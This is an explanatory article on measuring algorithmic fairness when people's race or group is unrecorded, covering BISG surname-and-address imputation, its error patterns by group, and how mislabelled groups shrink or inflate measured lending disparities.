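# Fairness Guarantees When Group Membership Is Uncertain

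## What does a fairness guarantee promise, and why does it need group data?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat groups of people, such as races or sexes, alike. The usual tests split people by group and compare how each group fared, so the analyst needs to know everyone's group, and often nobody does. Suppose a US lender uses a model to approve car loans and wants to show that the model treats Black and white applicants alike. The lender has every application and every decision, but no record of race. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, note that US lenders are allowed to collect race or ethnicity for mortgages but not for car loans, credit cards or student loans. The lender can guess race from surnames and addresses, most often with a method named Bayesian Improved Surname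 Geocoding (BISG), but any claim it then makes about fairness depends on those guesses.

### The measures, worked on one table

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories according to their features. The lender's model, for example, sorts applicants into "approve" and "decline". A selection rule picks a limited number of people from a pool. If a lender has money for only 100 loans and gives them to the 100 applicants with the highest scores, choosing one applicant can mean turning down another. The same fairness measures apply to both kinds of rule. Suppose that 200 people apply and that somebody knows which of them would repay, although no real lender knows this.

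| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: applicants | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Group A: approvals | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Group B: applicants | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Group B: approvals | 28 | 12 | 40 |

Demographic disparity is the advantaged group's approval rate minus the disadvantaged group's. Here it is 60% minus 40%, or 20 percentage points. Demographic parity requires every group to have the same approval rate, so this model fails it.

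*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed two conditions that also take account of who would have repaid. Equal opportunity requires every group to have the same true positive rate, the share of people who would repay that the model approves. This rate is 80% (48 of 60) in group A and 70% (28 of 40) in group B. Equalized odds also requires the same false positive rate, the share of people who would default that the model approves. This rate is 30% (12 of 40) in group A and 20% (12 of 60) in group B, so the model fails both conditions. It would meet equalized odds if it approved 32 of the repayers and 18 of the defaulters in group B. Group B would then have 50 approvals to group A's 60, leaving a demographic disparity of 10 points.

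Hardt and colleagues think demographic parity is a poor goal for two reasons, both of which can be seen in the table. A perfect model would approve the 60 repayers in group A and the 40 in group B, which gives the same 20-point disparity as the flawed model. And a lender could reach parity by choosing 50 people carefully in group A and 50 at random in group B. Equalized odds, however, treats the repayment data as given and ignores why group B was less likely to repay. Anyone who thinks earlier unfairness caused the repayment gap has a reason to prefer demographic parity, which still reflects that gap. Hardt and colleagues prove that situations with different causes, which people might judge quite differently, can produce identical figures, so statistics of this kind won't settle the dispute.

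All these measures need the group column. Equalized odds needs the decision, outcome and group for the same people, while demographic disparity doesn't need the outcome. Without the group labels, the table shows only 200 applicants and 100 approvals. Even if the lender knows that each group has 100 members, those totals are consistent with any disparity from 100 points in favour of group A to 100 points in favour of group B. Keeping race out of the model doesn't rule out a disparity either, because the model can use other features that predict race.

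### An audit, a constraint and a guarantee

"Our model is fair" can mean several things, which people often confuse. An audit result describes decisions the lender has already made. If the labels are right, "the disparity among these 200 applicants was 20 points" is a fact about those 200 people. The audit doesn't settle what to do about the disparity, which Kallus and colleagues leave to the legal and ethical context.

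A constraint is an instruction to the training procedure: find the most accurate model among those whose disparity on the training data stays under a limit. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) expresses demographic parity as one condition per group, with some slack c:

|approval rate of the group − overall approval rate| ≤ c

In the table, the overall rate is 50% and each group's rate differs from it by 10 points. If the lender sets c at 5 points, the model has to change, but the two groups' rates may still differ by 10 points. Those 10 points are the fairness tolerance, the largest disparity the method allows.

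A fairness guarantee covers future decisions. It normally takes a form such as "with probability at least 95%, the disparity in the whole population exceeds the disparity in the training data by no more than a stated margin", where the probability refers to the chance selection of people for the training data. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) points out that most guarantees that extend beyond the training data cover a model's accuracy but not its fairness.

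Meeting a fairness constraint on training data doesn't guarantee that a model will meet it on new data. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, improved how well models satisfy their constraints at evaluation time by fitting the model on one dataset and enforcing the constraint on another. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) found that neural networks can look fairer on their training data than on new data, just as they can look more accurate. A small sample alone can make the measured disparity very imprecise. If the 200 applicants are a random sample of future applicants, a 95% confidence interval for the 20-point disparity runs from roughly 6 to 34 points.

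*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) proves that a parity gap measured on training data carries over to the population if the model hasn't adapted too closely to that data and no group makes up a vanishingly small share of the population. Most guarantees also assume that future applicants come from the same mix as past ones. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) relaxes this assumption with guarantees that hold across a range of group compositions.

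None of this corrects a wrong group label. A person's true group is the one they belong to by the audit's chosen standard, and their recorded group is the one in the data. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) warn in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* that a model that satisfies a constraint on the recorded groups may not satisfy it on the true ones. The lender could audit, train and prove a theorem without error, and the results might still hold only for the recorded groups.

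### How the group column goes wrong

The car lender must infer each borrower's group from a proxy, which is an observed feature (or a prediction from such features) that stands in for the true group. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used one such proxy, BISG, to support a case against Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers, which ended in a $98 million settlement.

Even when lenders are allowed to ask for group data, applicants may not answer. Richardson's *Lending Trends by Borrower and Neighborhood Characteristics* reports that about 600,000 of roughly 5.3 million US home loan records in 2024 had no race or ethnicity. What looks like a refusal can also be misreporting by the lender. The CFPB (2023) found that hundreds of Bank of America loan officers had failed to ask applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex, and had then falsely recorded that the applicants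 chose not to answer. The bank paid a $12 million penalty. Other lenders may have done the same. The CFPB counted more than 7,000 loan officers nationwide who entered "not provided" on at least 95% of their applications in 2022.

Third-party and outdated records are harder to spot because the column looks complete. Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, linked the health records of 5.86 million US patients to their census and survey answers. Race was missing from the health records of 19.3% of patients, and for another 8.0% the two sources disagreed. Earlier studies had found receptionists and clinicians deciding a patient's race themselves. People also change their answers, so an old record can be wrong now even if it was right when it was made. Disagreement between the two sources was lowest for white, Black and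 Asian patients and highest for American Indian, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients.

Finally, an organisation may blur the labels on purpose to protect privacy. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn does this. About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have reported their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. The system randomizes each answer before using it. With six categories and a privacy setting ε, it keeps the true answer with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 5) and otherwise switches to one of the other five at random. For example, at ε = 2 it would keep about 60% of answers. The system then combines the randomized answers with BISG estimates, so a single disparity figure reflects non-response, inference and deliberate noise.

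### Errors that follow the decision

It matters who gets wrong labels as well as how often labels are wrong. Labelling error is independent if, among people of the same true group, those who got the loan and those who didn't are equally likely to have a wrong label. If their chances differ, the error is decision-dependent. LinkedIn's randomization makes error independent by design, because the random draw doesn't depend on how any ranking system treated the member.

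Texas highway patrol records are an example of the second kind. Until November 2015, troopers recorded a driver's race by their own "best judgement". The state published search statistics by race, and a common test for bias compares how often searches of each race turn up contraband. A trooper who searched Hispanic drivers on little evidence would have many failed searches, and could improve the figures by recording some of those drivers as white. *Not so black and white* (Luh, 2022) estimated each driver's race from name and home ZIP code, and found that probable Hispanics were 9% more likely to be recorded as white after a failed search than after a successful one, against an average rate of 25.7%. A one-standard-deviation increase in a trooper's estimated bias went with a 17% higher recorded success rate for Hispanic searches, which made more biased troopers look fairer. The race estimates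 can be wrong, but this worries me less than it might because errors should affect failed and successful searches about equally, and the finding is a difference between the two.

[Correction to the last sentence above, which came out garbled and should read: "Luh's 'true' race is itself a guess from names, but bad guesses should fall on failed and successful searches about equally, and the finding is a difference between the two."]

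Errors in group labels can be correlated with a lender's decisions even when nobody lies. Suppose BISG tends to label Black applicants as white when they live in mostly white neighbourhoods, and these applicants also have higher incomes and are approved more often than other Black applicants. Black applicants who are approved will then be mislabelled more often than those who are denied. The lender can't tell from its own file whether this is happening, because the check requires applicants' true groups.

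### Whose answer counts as true

An auditor needs a standard for the right label before calling one wrong. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) distinguishes the race a person claims, the race others take them to be, and the race they believe others see. These can differ for the same person.

Self-identification is the usual standard, and the US census moved to it in 1960. People know things about their own ancestry and identity that an onlooker doesn't, and their answer doesn't depend on who records it. Records that rely on other methods can miss many people. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a comparison in which health records correctly identified only 70.9% of the patients who reported being Black. But self-identification is not fully reliable either. Around 6% of people gave different answers in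 the 2000 and 2010 censuses, and because one person fills in the census form for a whole household, many "self-reports" come from someone else in the household.

The case for using perceived group membership, rather than what a person reports on a census, is that someone who discriminates acts on what they see. Airbnb audits its rental platform by perceived race, which Fortune (2022) reported the company determined from first names and profile photos. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports that guests perceived as Black succeeded in 94.8% of booking attempts in 2023, compared with 96.2% for guests perceived as white.

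Gera and Pierson (2024), in *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race*, used differences in how police perceived the same driver's race to test for bias in searches. They compared stops of the same driver for 54,170 drivers in Arizona, Colorado and Texas whom police had recorded as white at one stop and Hispanic at another. The same driver was 0.4 percentage points more likely to be searched when perceived as Hispanic, a sizeable gap given the average search rate of 1.7%. An audit using self-identified race could not detect this gap because it would put all of a driver's stops in one group. However, the test covers only drivers whose race police perceive inconsistently, and a search might itself change how an officer perceives the driver's race.

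Luh used Texas records, as did Gera and Pierson, but they interpret the recorded race of drivers differently. Luh treats an entry of "white" for a probable Hispanic driver as one that may be false, while Gera and Pierson normally treat it as evidence of how the officer perceived the driver. Gera and Pierson excluded the periods in which earlier work suggested deliberate misrecording, and argue that any remaining misrecording would make their estimate of bias too low.

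The right benchmark therefore depends on the question, and sometimes neither standard fits. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Gender Shades, an audit of facial analysis software that grouped faces by skin type because racial categories change with time and place and cover a wide range of appearances. The car lender's model gets no information about applicants' appearance, so self-identified race is the natural benchmark for testing whether Black borrowers get fewer loans. If a salesperson then sets the interest rate face to face, perceived race is the better benchmark for that step, and the same applicant may belong to different true groups in the two audits.

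## How is group membership inferred, and who is misclassified?

Once the car lender has chosen self-identified race as its standard, it can use BISG to turn each applicant's surname and address into a probability for each racial group. Health researchers developed the method in the 2000s, and analysts now also use it to study lending, voting and policing.

### From a name and an address to a probability

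BISG relies on two sets of US census figures. The first, P(r | s), is the share of people with surname s who belong to race r. The second, P(g | r), is the share of people of race r who live in area g.

The chance that a person with surname s both belongs to race r and lives in area g is P(r | s) × P(g | r, s). No public table gives the second term, which would be, for example, the share of Black people named Johnson who live in one particular neighbourhood. BISG uses P(g | r) in its place, the share of all Black people who live there. The swap is valid only if surname and residence are independent among people of the same race. Dividing by the total across all races (Bayes' rule) then gives the formula that Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) set out in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*:

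P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)], summing over every race r′

Suppose that 60% of people with an applicant's surname are white and 40% are Black. The applicant's area is home to 1 in 100,000 of the country's white people and 6 in 100,000 of its Black people. Multiplying the surname and area figures gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for Black (the 100,000s cancel). The probability that the applicant is Black is 2.4 / (0.6 + 2.4), or 80%.

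That figure is plausible even though the surname mostly belongs to white people. Only about 12% of Americans are Black, so a surname that is 40% Black is already strong evidence that someone is Black. The area is further evidence, since on 2020 census totals it would have about 2,400 Black and 1,900 white residents.

Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) multiplies each product by one more term, the share of people of that race who have the applicant's first name. If the first name is three times as common among white people as among Black people, the white product rises to 1.8 and the probability that the applicant is Black falls to 2.4 / 4.2, or 57%. BIFSG also requires the stronger assumption that, among people of the same race, first name, surname and residence are all independent of one another.

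Many people have names that the census tables leave out. The latest files, released in April 2026, cover 156,620 surnames and 53,616 first names, each with at least 100 bearers. About 10% of the population has an unlisted surname, and for them standard BISG uses only the racial make-up of the area. In *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) found that 16 to 18% of Asian voters and 10 to 12% of Hispanic voters in North Carolina and Florida have unlisted surnames, compared with 6 to 11% of white voters. They trained a neural network to estimate the racial make-up of people with an unlisted name from similar names. For North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, a version trained on full names cut the average error in a neighbourhood's estimated Hispanic share from 12.2 percentage points to 3.0.

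Zero census counts in small areas cause a different problem. If the census counted no Asian residents on a block, P(g | Asian) is zero, and BISG gives everyone there a zero probability of being Asian, however distinctive their surname. *Addressing census data problems in race imputation* (Imai, Olivella and Rosenman, 2022) develops a fully Bayesian version that treats census counts as measurements with error, so a count of zero no longer rules a group out. The problem is largest for Asian people. Given one Asian and one non-Asian person chosen at random, BISG gives the Asian person the higher probability of being Asian 91% of the time on blocks with non-zero counts, but 82% of the time overall.

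The same work added first and middle names from Southern voter files, and analysts still use it. Cannon and Rosenman (2026), in *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms*, applied it to Los Angeles, where voter files don't record race. They estimated that white people made up 43% of the voters who elected the current city council, compared with 29% of residents.

### Accuracy by group

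Some Southern states ask voters for their race, so researchers can check estimates against the voters' answers. In *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, Argyle and Barber (2024) assigned each voter in Florida and North Carolina the most probable race under BISG, with party registration as an extra input. In *STRATA*, Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025) tested a newer method on voters in Florida, Georgia and North Carolina. It uses a neural network that processes names letter by letter alongside 13 census figures about the area, and a second model that adjusts the output. The table gives the share of each group that each method labelled correctly.

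| Self-reported group | BISG, Florida | BISG, North Carolina | STRATA, three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 93.3% | 93.1% | 95.2% |
| Black | 66.5% | 65.9% | 79.7% |
| Hispanic | 84.9% | 76.3% | 88.4% |
| Asian | 52.5% | 66.0% | 70.6% |
| Other | 0.3% | 0.6% | 5.6% |

BISG was about 85% accurate overall in both states, but its error rate for Black voters was one in three. Overall accuracy is a weak test when most voters are white. On the STRATA test set, labelling everybody white would be 65.5% accurate. Classification failed almost completely for the group in the last row, which includes Native Americans, so an audit that relied on these labels could show almost nothing about them.

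The table's columns cover different voters, but Chalavadi and colleagues compared several methods more directly by running them on one set of 981,288 voters. STRATA was right for 88.8% of them and labelled 17.8% of non-white voters as white. The software gave a BISG prediction for only about nine-tenths of the voters. Among those, BISG was right for 82.3% and labelled 28.0% of non-white voters as white. An earlier version of the paper gave this last figure as 41.8%, which the team withdrew because it came from a different experiment. BIFSG, tested on an even smaller subset, was right for 85.9% but labelled 31.2% of non-white voters as white. STRATA also had the advantage of training on other voters from the same three states, so its lead might shrink elsewhere.

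### Income, neighbours and relatives

Argyle and Barber found that, within each group, these errors vary with neighbourhood income, so they matter more than random errors would. BISG mislabelled about half of Black voters in areas with a median income of $50,000 to $60,000, and nearly all Black voters in the wealthiest areas. For white voters, it made the most errors in the poorest areas. Surnames such as Johnson and Brown are common among both Black and white Americans, so BISG relies on the address to distinguish them and tends to label a Black person named Johnson in a mostly white suburb as white.

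The people BISG labels as Black are therefore poorer than Black people in general. Black voters in North Carolina lived in areas with a median income of $48,435, but the estimate based on BISG labels was $41,193. This difference makes decision-dependent error likely for the car lender.

Argyle and Barber reduced misclassification with a second model that adjusts BISG's output using personal and neighbourhood data, including party registration and campaign donations. It cut the share of Black voters mislabelled in North Carolina from 34.1% to 27.1%. A car lender doesn't have borrowers' party or donation records, and it would need to know the race of some applicants to train a substitute model on its own data.

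Dasanaike and Imai think the income pattern comes largely from surnames missing from the census table, because it weakened considerably once their network supplied estimates for those names. This seems too optimistic for Black voters. The test covered only people with unlisted surnames, who made up about 8% of the Black voters in the sample, while BISG mislabels about a third of all Black voters. Better estimates for rare names don't help Black voters named Johnson or Brown, since those surnames are already in the table.

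The independence assumption also fails because people live near their relatives, who often share their surname, and near others of the same national origin. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) gives the example of Fort Lee, New Jersey, where Korean surnames are common, while Asian surnames across the river in Manhattan are much more likely to be Chinese. BISG uses the same mix of surnames for Asian residents of both places.

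To isolate the effect of this assumption, they built BISG's tables from the same voters they tested it on, so the inputs were exact. BISG still undercounted Hispanic voters in 88% of Florida's counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of them. It undercounted Asian and Pacific Islander voters in 90% of counties.

Their correction, raking, rescales the estimates until they match two known totals: the number of voters with each surname in each place, and the number of voters of each race in the state. In a separate test on Florida voters in 2020, raking cut the average error from 10% to 4%. The lender knows its applicants' surnames and addresses, but it has no equivalent of the national survey that supplies the racial totals for voters.

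### Married surnames

Most married women in the United States take their husband's surname. BISG and BIFSG therefore use the husband's surname as evidence of the wife's race, even when the couple belong to different racial groups. Researchers had long mentioned this problem in passing, and Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, measured it using records of more than 38 million voters in the six states whose voter files include self-reported race.

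BIFSG correctly labelled 55.2% of Asian women and 64.8% of Asian men. Among Hispanic voters, it correctly labelled 79.0% of women and 85.8% of men. The gap was about one point among white voters, and among Black voters the method was slightly more accurate for women than for men. The gap among Hispanic voters grew from 2.5 points at ages 18 to 25 to 9.7 points at ages 36 to 50, as one would expect if marriage were a cause.

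North Carolina's old voter files allow a sharper test because they show women's surnames before they changed them. Dasanaike classified the same women under both names. The files don't record marriages, so Dasanaike inferred couples from shared addresses and similar ages.

| Women who share a surname with their partner | Correct with current surname | Correct with earlier surname |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic, partner of another race | 10.9% | 50.6% |
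| Asian, partner of another race | 13.5% | 40.1% |
| Hispanic, Hispanic partner | 72.5% | 66.6% |
| Asian, Asian partner | 72.0% | 67.6% |

Accuracy rose only where the partner was of another race, which is good evidence that the surname itself caused the errors. But these errors account for only part of the gap between men and women. Leaving out women who share a surname with a partner of another race reduces the gap among Asian people from 9.6 points to 4.9, and the study doesn't explain the rest.

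The errors also bias later estimates, because these women differ from other women of their race. Among Asian women registered with one of the two main parties, 35.4% of those with a white partner were Democrats, compared with 51.9% of those with an Asian partner. Dasanaike derives the bias in an average that weights each woman by her estimated probability of belonging to the group:

bias = δ × m(1 − m)(a₁ − a₂) / [m·a₂ + (1 − m)·a₁]

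Here m is the share of the group's women who have the surname of a husband of another race. The method gives these women an average probability a₂ of belonging to their true group, and gives the group's other women an average probability a₁. The difference δ is the average outcome of the group's other women minus that of the women with such surnames. The formula leaves out women of other races whom the method wrongly counts in the group.

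Suppose that m is 13%, a₂ is 15% and a₁ is 60%, and that the lender approves Asian women who have a husband's surname from another group 10 percentage points more often than other Asian women. These women make up 13% of Asian women but get only 3.6% of the weight in the estimate, so the estimated approval rate for Asian women is 0.9 points too low.

Married surnames can also bias more sophisticated methods. BIRDiE, which estimates outcomes by race from BISG probabilities, assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and area, and married surnames violate that assumption. Asian women were 5.2 percentage points more likely than Asian men to be registered as Democrats, but BIRDiE estimated the gap at 9.4 points. Using maiden names where they could be identified from the files, and otherwise ignoring surnames that women shared with a partner, cut the overstatement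 from 4.2 points to 1.2. The same correction made the estimate of the turnout gap between Black women and Black men less accurate, because it discarded useful information about race.

Marriage can make the address misleading instead of the surname. In Lebanon, a wife keeps her surname, but her voter registration moves to her husband's home locality. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) introduced a version of BISG that uses lists of names typical of each group, for places without census surname tables. When Dasanaike used this version, it correctly identified the religious sect of 88.6% of women registered with their own sect, but only 29.4% of women registered with another. Using the name alone correctly identified 52.0% of the second group.

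### Calibration, accuracy and undercounting

Probabilities are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that 80% of applicants given an 80% probability of being Black are Black. Accuracy is the share of people whose most probable group is their true one. A method can be well calibrated without being very accurate. For example, giving every American a 12% probability of being Black would be well calibrated for the country as a whole but would not help identify which Americans are Black.

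Calibrated probabilities can still produce badly wrong counts if an analyst assigns everyone to their most probable group. Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants, all Black or white. For 900 of them the probability of being Black is 20%, and for the other 100 it is 80%. If these probabilities are right, adding them up gives the correct number of Black applicants, about 180 + 80 = 260. Assigning each person to the more probable group gives only 100, because it counts about 180 Black applicants in the larger group as white and about 20 white applicants in the smaller group as Black.

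Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, prove that when probabilities are calibrated, the overcount of any group, as a share of everyone, can't exceed the average probability the model places on wrong groups. In the example, that limit is 32 percentage points, and white applicants are overcounted by 16. The limit falls as prediction improves but reaches zero only when prediction is perfect.

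They found the same kind of undercount in a widely used commercial voter file. In North Carolina, the file had 28.2% fewer voters labelled Black than reported being Black, a difference of more than 400,000 people. Poorly calibrated probabilities accounted for 16.3 percentage points of this shortfall, and assigning each voter the most probable group accounted for the other 11.9. In 48 of the 50 states, the labels showed fewer voters of colour than the vendor's own probabilities implied. Hawaii was one of the exceptions. Its largest group is Asian, and the labels overcounted Asian voters there, so the method favours whichever group is locally most common. Labelling only voters whose top probability reached 80% made the North Carolina counts worse and left out 32% of voters.

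An analyst who only needs totals can avoid the problem by averaging the probabilities. In Florida, Chasalow and colleagues found that assigning each voter to the most probable group overstated the white share of voters by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging understated the white share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8. Auditors can likewise estimate disparity from one label per person (a thresholded estimate) or from the probabilities (a weighted estimate).

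Some tasks, such as deciding whom to contact, need one label per person. Dong and colleagues chose all the labels together so that the group totals matched those implied by the probabilities. In North Carolina, this reduced accuracy from 84.4% to 84.1%. Drawing each label at random according to its probabilities also matched those totals on average, but accuracy fell to 77.6%. If the probabilities are wrong, neither method can correct the resulting errors in the totals.

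Calibration across a whole population also doesn't guarantee calibration within every part of it. Dasanaike and Imai found BISG and BIFSG reasonably well calibrated across all voters in North Carolina and Florida, but the estimated probability of being Asian is far too low for Asian women with a white husband's surname. The lender's applicants are also not a random sample of residents. In the earlier example, a surname and area gave an 80% probability of being Black. If white residents there with that surname are twice as likely to apply for a car loan as Black residents with it, only 67% of those applicants are Black, but BISG would still give each of them an 80% probability.

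## How do wrong group labels distort a measured disparity?

Suppose the car lender gives every applicant one recorded group, A or B, and compares the two approval rates. If some labels are wrong, each recorded group mixes people from both true groups, so its approval rate is a mixture too.

### Independent error

Call the true approval rates a and b. Let p_A be the share of people recorded as A who truly belong to A, and p_B the share of people recorded as B who truly belong to B. When labelling error is independent, the members of B whom the lender records as A have the same approval rate as the rest of B. The recorded approval rates are then:

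recorded A: p_A × a + (1 − p_A) × b

recorded B: p_B × b + (1 − p_B) × a

Subtracting one from the other gives the shrinkage formula:

recorded gap = true gap × (p_A + p_B − 1)

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) prove an equivalent result in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* and apply it to labels with noise added for privacy and to forms on which some members of a group leave the question blank. The factor is 1 when every label is correct. It falls to 0 when labels are assigned at random, because both recorded groups then contain the same mix of people.

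Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 900 in group A and 100 in group B, with true approval rates of 60% and 40%. In each group, 10% of the labels are wrong at random, so the lender records 90 members of A as B and 10 members of B as A. Recorded group B has 180 people, half of whom belong to A, so its approval rate is 50%. Recorded group A has 820 people, 810 of whom belong to A, so its approval rate is 59.8%, close to the true 60%. Mislabeling 10% of applicants therefore shrinks the measured gap from 20 points to 9.8.

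The distortion depends heavily on the groups' relative sizes. With the same 10% error rate and two equal groups, the lender would measure a disparity of 16 points. If B were only 1% of the population, it would measure 1.6 points, because mislabelled members of A would far outnumber the real members of B among those labelled B. An auditor who knows only that the labels are 90% accurate can't tell which case applies.

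With two groups and labels better than chance, independent error can't create a gap or reverse one. Sampling error aside, the true gap is at least as large as the measured one. With three groups, the measured gap can be larger than the true one. Suppose the approval rates are 60% in A, 50% in B and 20% in C, and a fifth of the people recorded as B belong to C. The recorded rate for B falls to 44%, so the measured gap between A and B is 16 points, while the true gap is 10.

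### Decision-dependent error

Critics of the Ally Bank case cited studies in which BISG had exaggerated disparities, the opposite of what the two-group formula predicts. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) explains how this can happen.

In one example, two neighbourhoods have 100 loan applicants each. The richer one has 70 members of group A and 30 of group B, and the lender approves everyone there. The poorer one has 30 members of A and 70 of B, and the lender approves nobody. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who knows only people's addresses labels everyone as a member of their neighbourhood's majority group. Everyone labelled A was approved and nobody labelled B was, so the measured gap is 100 points.

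These labels are 70% accurate. If their errors had been independent, they would have shrunk the gap to 16 points. They widen it instead because all 30 members of B recorded as A got loans and none of the 30 members of A recorded as B did.

### Thresholded and weighted estimates

The auditor in this example used a thresholded estimate. It gives each person the group whose probability passes a cut-off (here 50%), drops anyone for whom no group passes, and compares the approval rates of the resulting groups. A weighted estimate avoids single labels. It counts an applicant from the richer neighbourhood as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B:

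weighted approval rate of a group = sum of approved applicants' probabilities of belonging to it / sum of all applicants' probabilities of belonging to it

The table shows both estimates for four lending policies in the same two neighbourhoods. "Income only" and "favours B locally" are examples from Chen and colleagues, and the other two are variations on them. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Lending policy | Approval in richer area (A, B) | Approval in poorer area (A, B) | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted |
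|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favours B locally | 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Favours A locally | 80%, 70% | 30%, 20% | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |
| Race only | 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% | 20 | 8 | 3.2 |

The weighted estimate is exactly right for the income-only policy and badly wrong for the race-only one. Chen and colleagues derive its error, which doesn't go away with more data:

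weighted rate − true rate = −(average covariance of group and approval within a cell) / (group's share of applicants)

A cell is a set of people with identical proxy values, such as everyone in one neighbourhood or, for BISG, everyone with the same surname in the same area. If a share p of a cell belongs to the group, the covariance is p(1 − p) multiplied by the difference in approval rates, members minus non-members. Under the policy that favours A locally, the covariance is 0.7 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.1 points in each neighbourhood. Half of all applicants belong to A, so the weighted rate for A is 2.1 / 0.5 = 4.2 points too low. The rate for B is 4.2 points too high, so the measured gap falls 8.4 points short.

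The weighted estimate is therefore reliable only if people in the same cell have the same chance of a loan whatever their race. That assumption is awkward in an audit for racial discrimination. If a lender considered only race, the estimated gap would be 3.2 points instead of the true 20. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) proves that with two groups, the weighted estimate always understates the gap if the same group has the advantage in every cell.

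Chen and colleagues point out that the assumption holds automatically if a model makes the decisions and the proxies include all of the model's inputs, because people in the same cell then get the same decision. The car lender's model, however, uses inputs such as income that BISG doesn't.

The thresholded estimate is harder to reason about because two kinds of difference affect it. One is again the difference between neighbours of different groups. The other is the difference between people who live mostly among their own group and members of the same group who live elsewhere, many of whom are put in the wrong group or dropped. The two effects can reinforce each other or partly cancel, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

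### What happened with real loans

Chen and colleagues tested both estimates on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which included applicants' self-reported race. The public records leave out surnames, so the group probabilities came only from the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract. The thresholded estimate overstated the gap between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while the weighted estimate understated it.

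This matches the "favours A locally" row of the table. Most people lived in tracts where white applicants had a higher approval rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, which lowered the weighted estimate. Black and Hispanic applicants in tracts dominated by their own group also had lower approval rates than those elsewhere, which raised the thresholded estimate.

The overstatement grew as the cut-off rose from 50% to 90%. The 90% cut-off left 63% of applicants without a label, compared with 6.5% at 50%, and those who still had one came from the most segregated tracts. Chen and colleagues warn against treating 50% as the right cut-off. The bias was smaller there because the two opposing effects happened to offset each other more closely, which may not happen in other data. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who live in more mixed areas, the thresholded estimate could err in either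 direction.

To measure racial differences in who sees certain ads, Meta still assigns users a race with BISG and a 50% cut-off. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Meta's outside reviewer acknowledged that this choice might affect the results but accepted it as best practice. I put little weight on that defence, since a common cut-off can still give a different answer from nearby cut-offs. LinkedIn's system avoids choosing a cut-off by using the probabilities directly, but Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that disparity estimates built on BISG can still be biased.

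*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) found that thresholded estimates erred in the other direction for 54,248 mortgage applications from the Los Angeles area in 2023. The Black approval rate was 86.9% of the white rate, 13.1 points short of parity, and thresholded and weighted estimates both understated this gap. When BISG used the racial mix of the whole metropolitan area, the weighted estimate was typically off by 10.6 points, enough to hide most of the gap.

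Fisher and colleagues' results may differ from the earlier study's partly because of how they obtained surnames. The Los Angeles records had none, so they gave each applicant a surname drawn at random from the names of that person's racial group. This made surname errors independent of the lender's decision, and independent errors tend to shrink measured gaps. The area's racial mix was also a poor match for the applicants, since 45% of residents were Hispanic but only 17% of applicants were.

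Other studies using real names also found understated disparities. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, report that BISG errors made racial gaps in small-business loan approval look 43% smaller, with a larger bias for traditional lenders than for online ones. Their benchmark was also a prediction, based on images, so the exact percentage is somewhat uncertain. McCartan and colleagues could compare BISG results with voters' self-reported race. In North Carolina, white and Black voters differed by 54.6 percentage points in Democratic registration, but the most popular way of using BISG gave a difference of 24.1 points.

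### Regression with inferred race

Many audits compare more than raw averages. An auditor may run a regression, which estimates how a price or decision differs by race among people who are alike in other respects, such as age. Xin and colleagues work out what happens when the regression uses inferred labels. Without other variables, the result for each recorded group is a mixture:

effect for a recorded group = sum over true groups of (share of the recorded group from that true group × that group's true effect)

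This extends the mixture from the start of the section to any number of groups. The comparison group, usually white people, is also a mixture.

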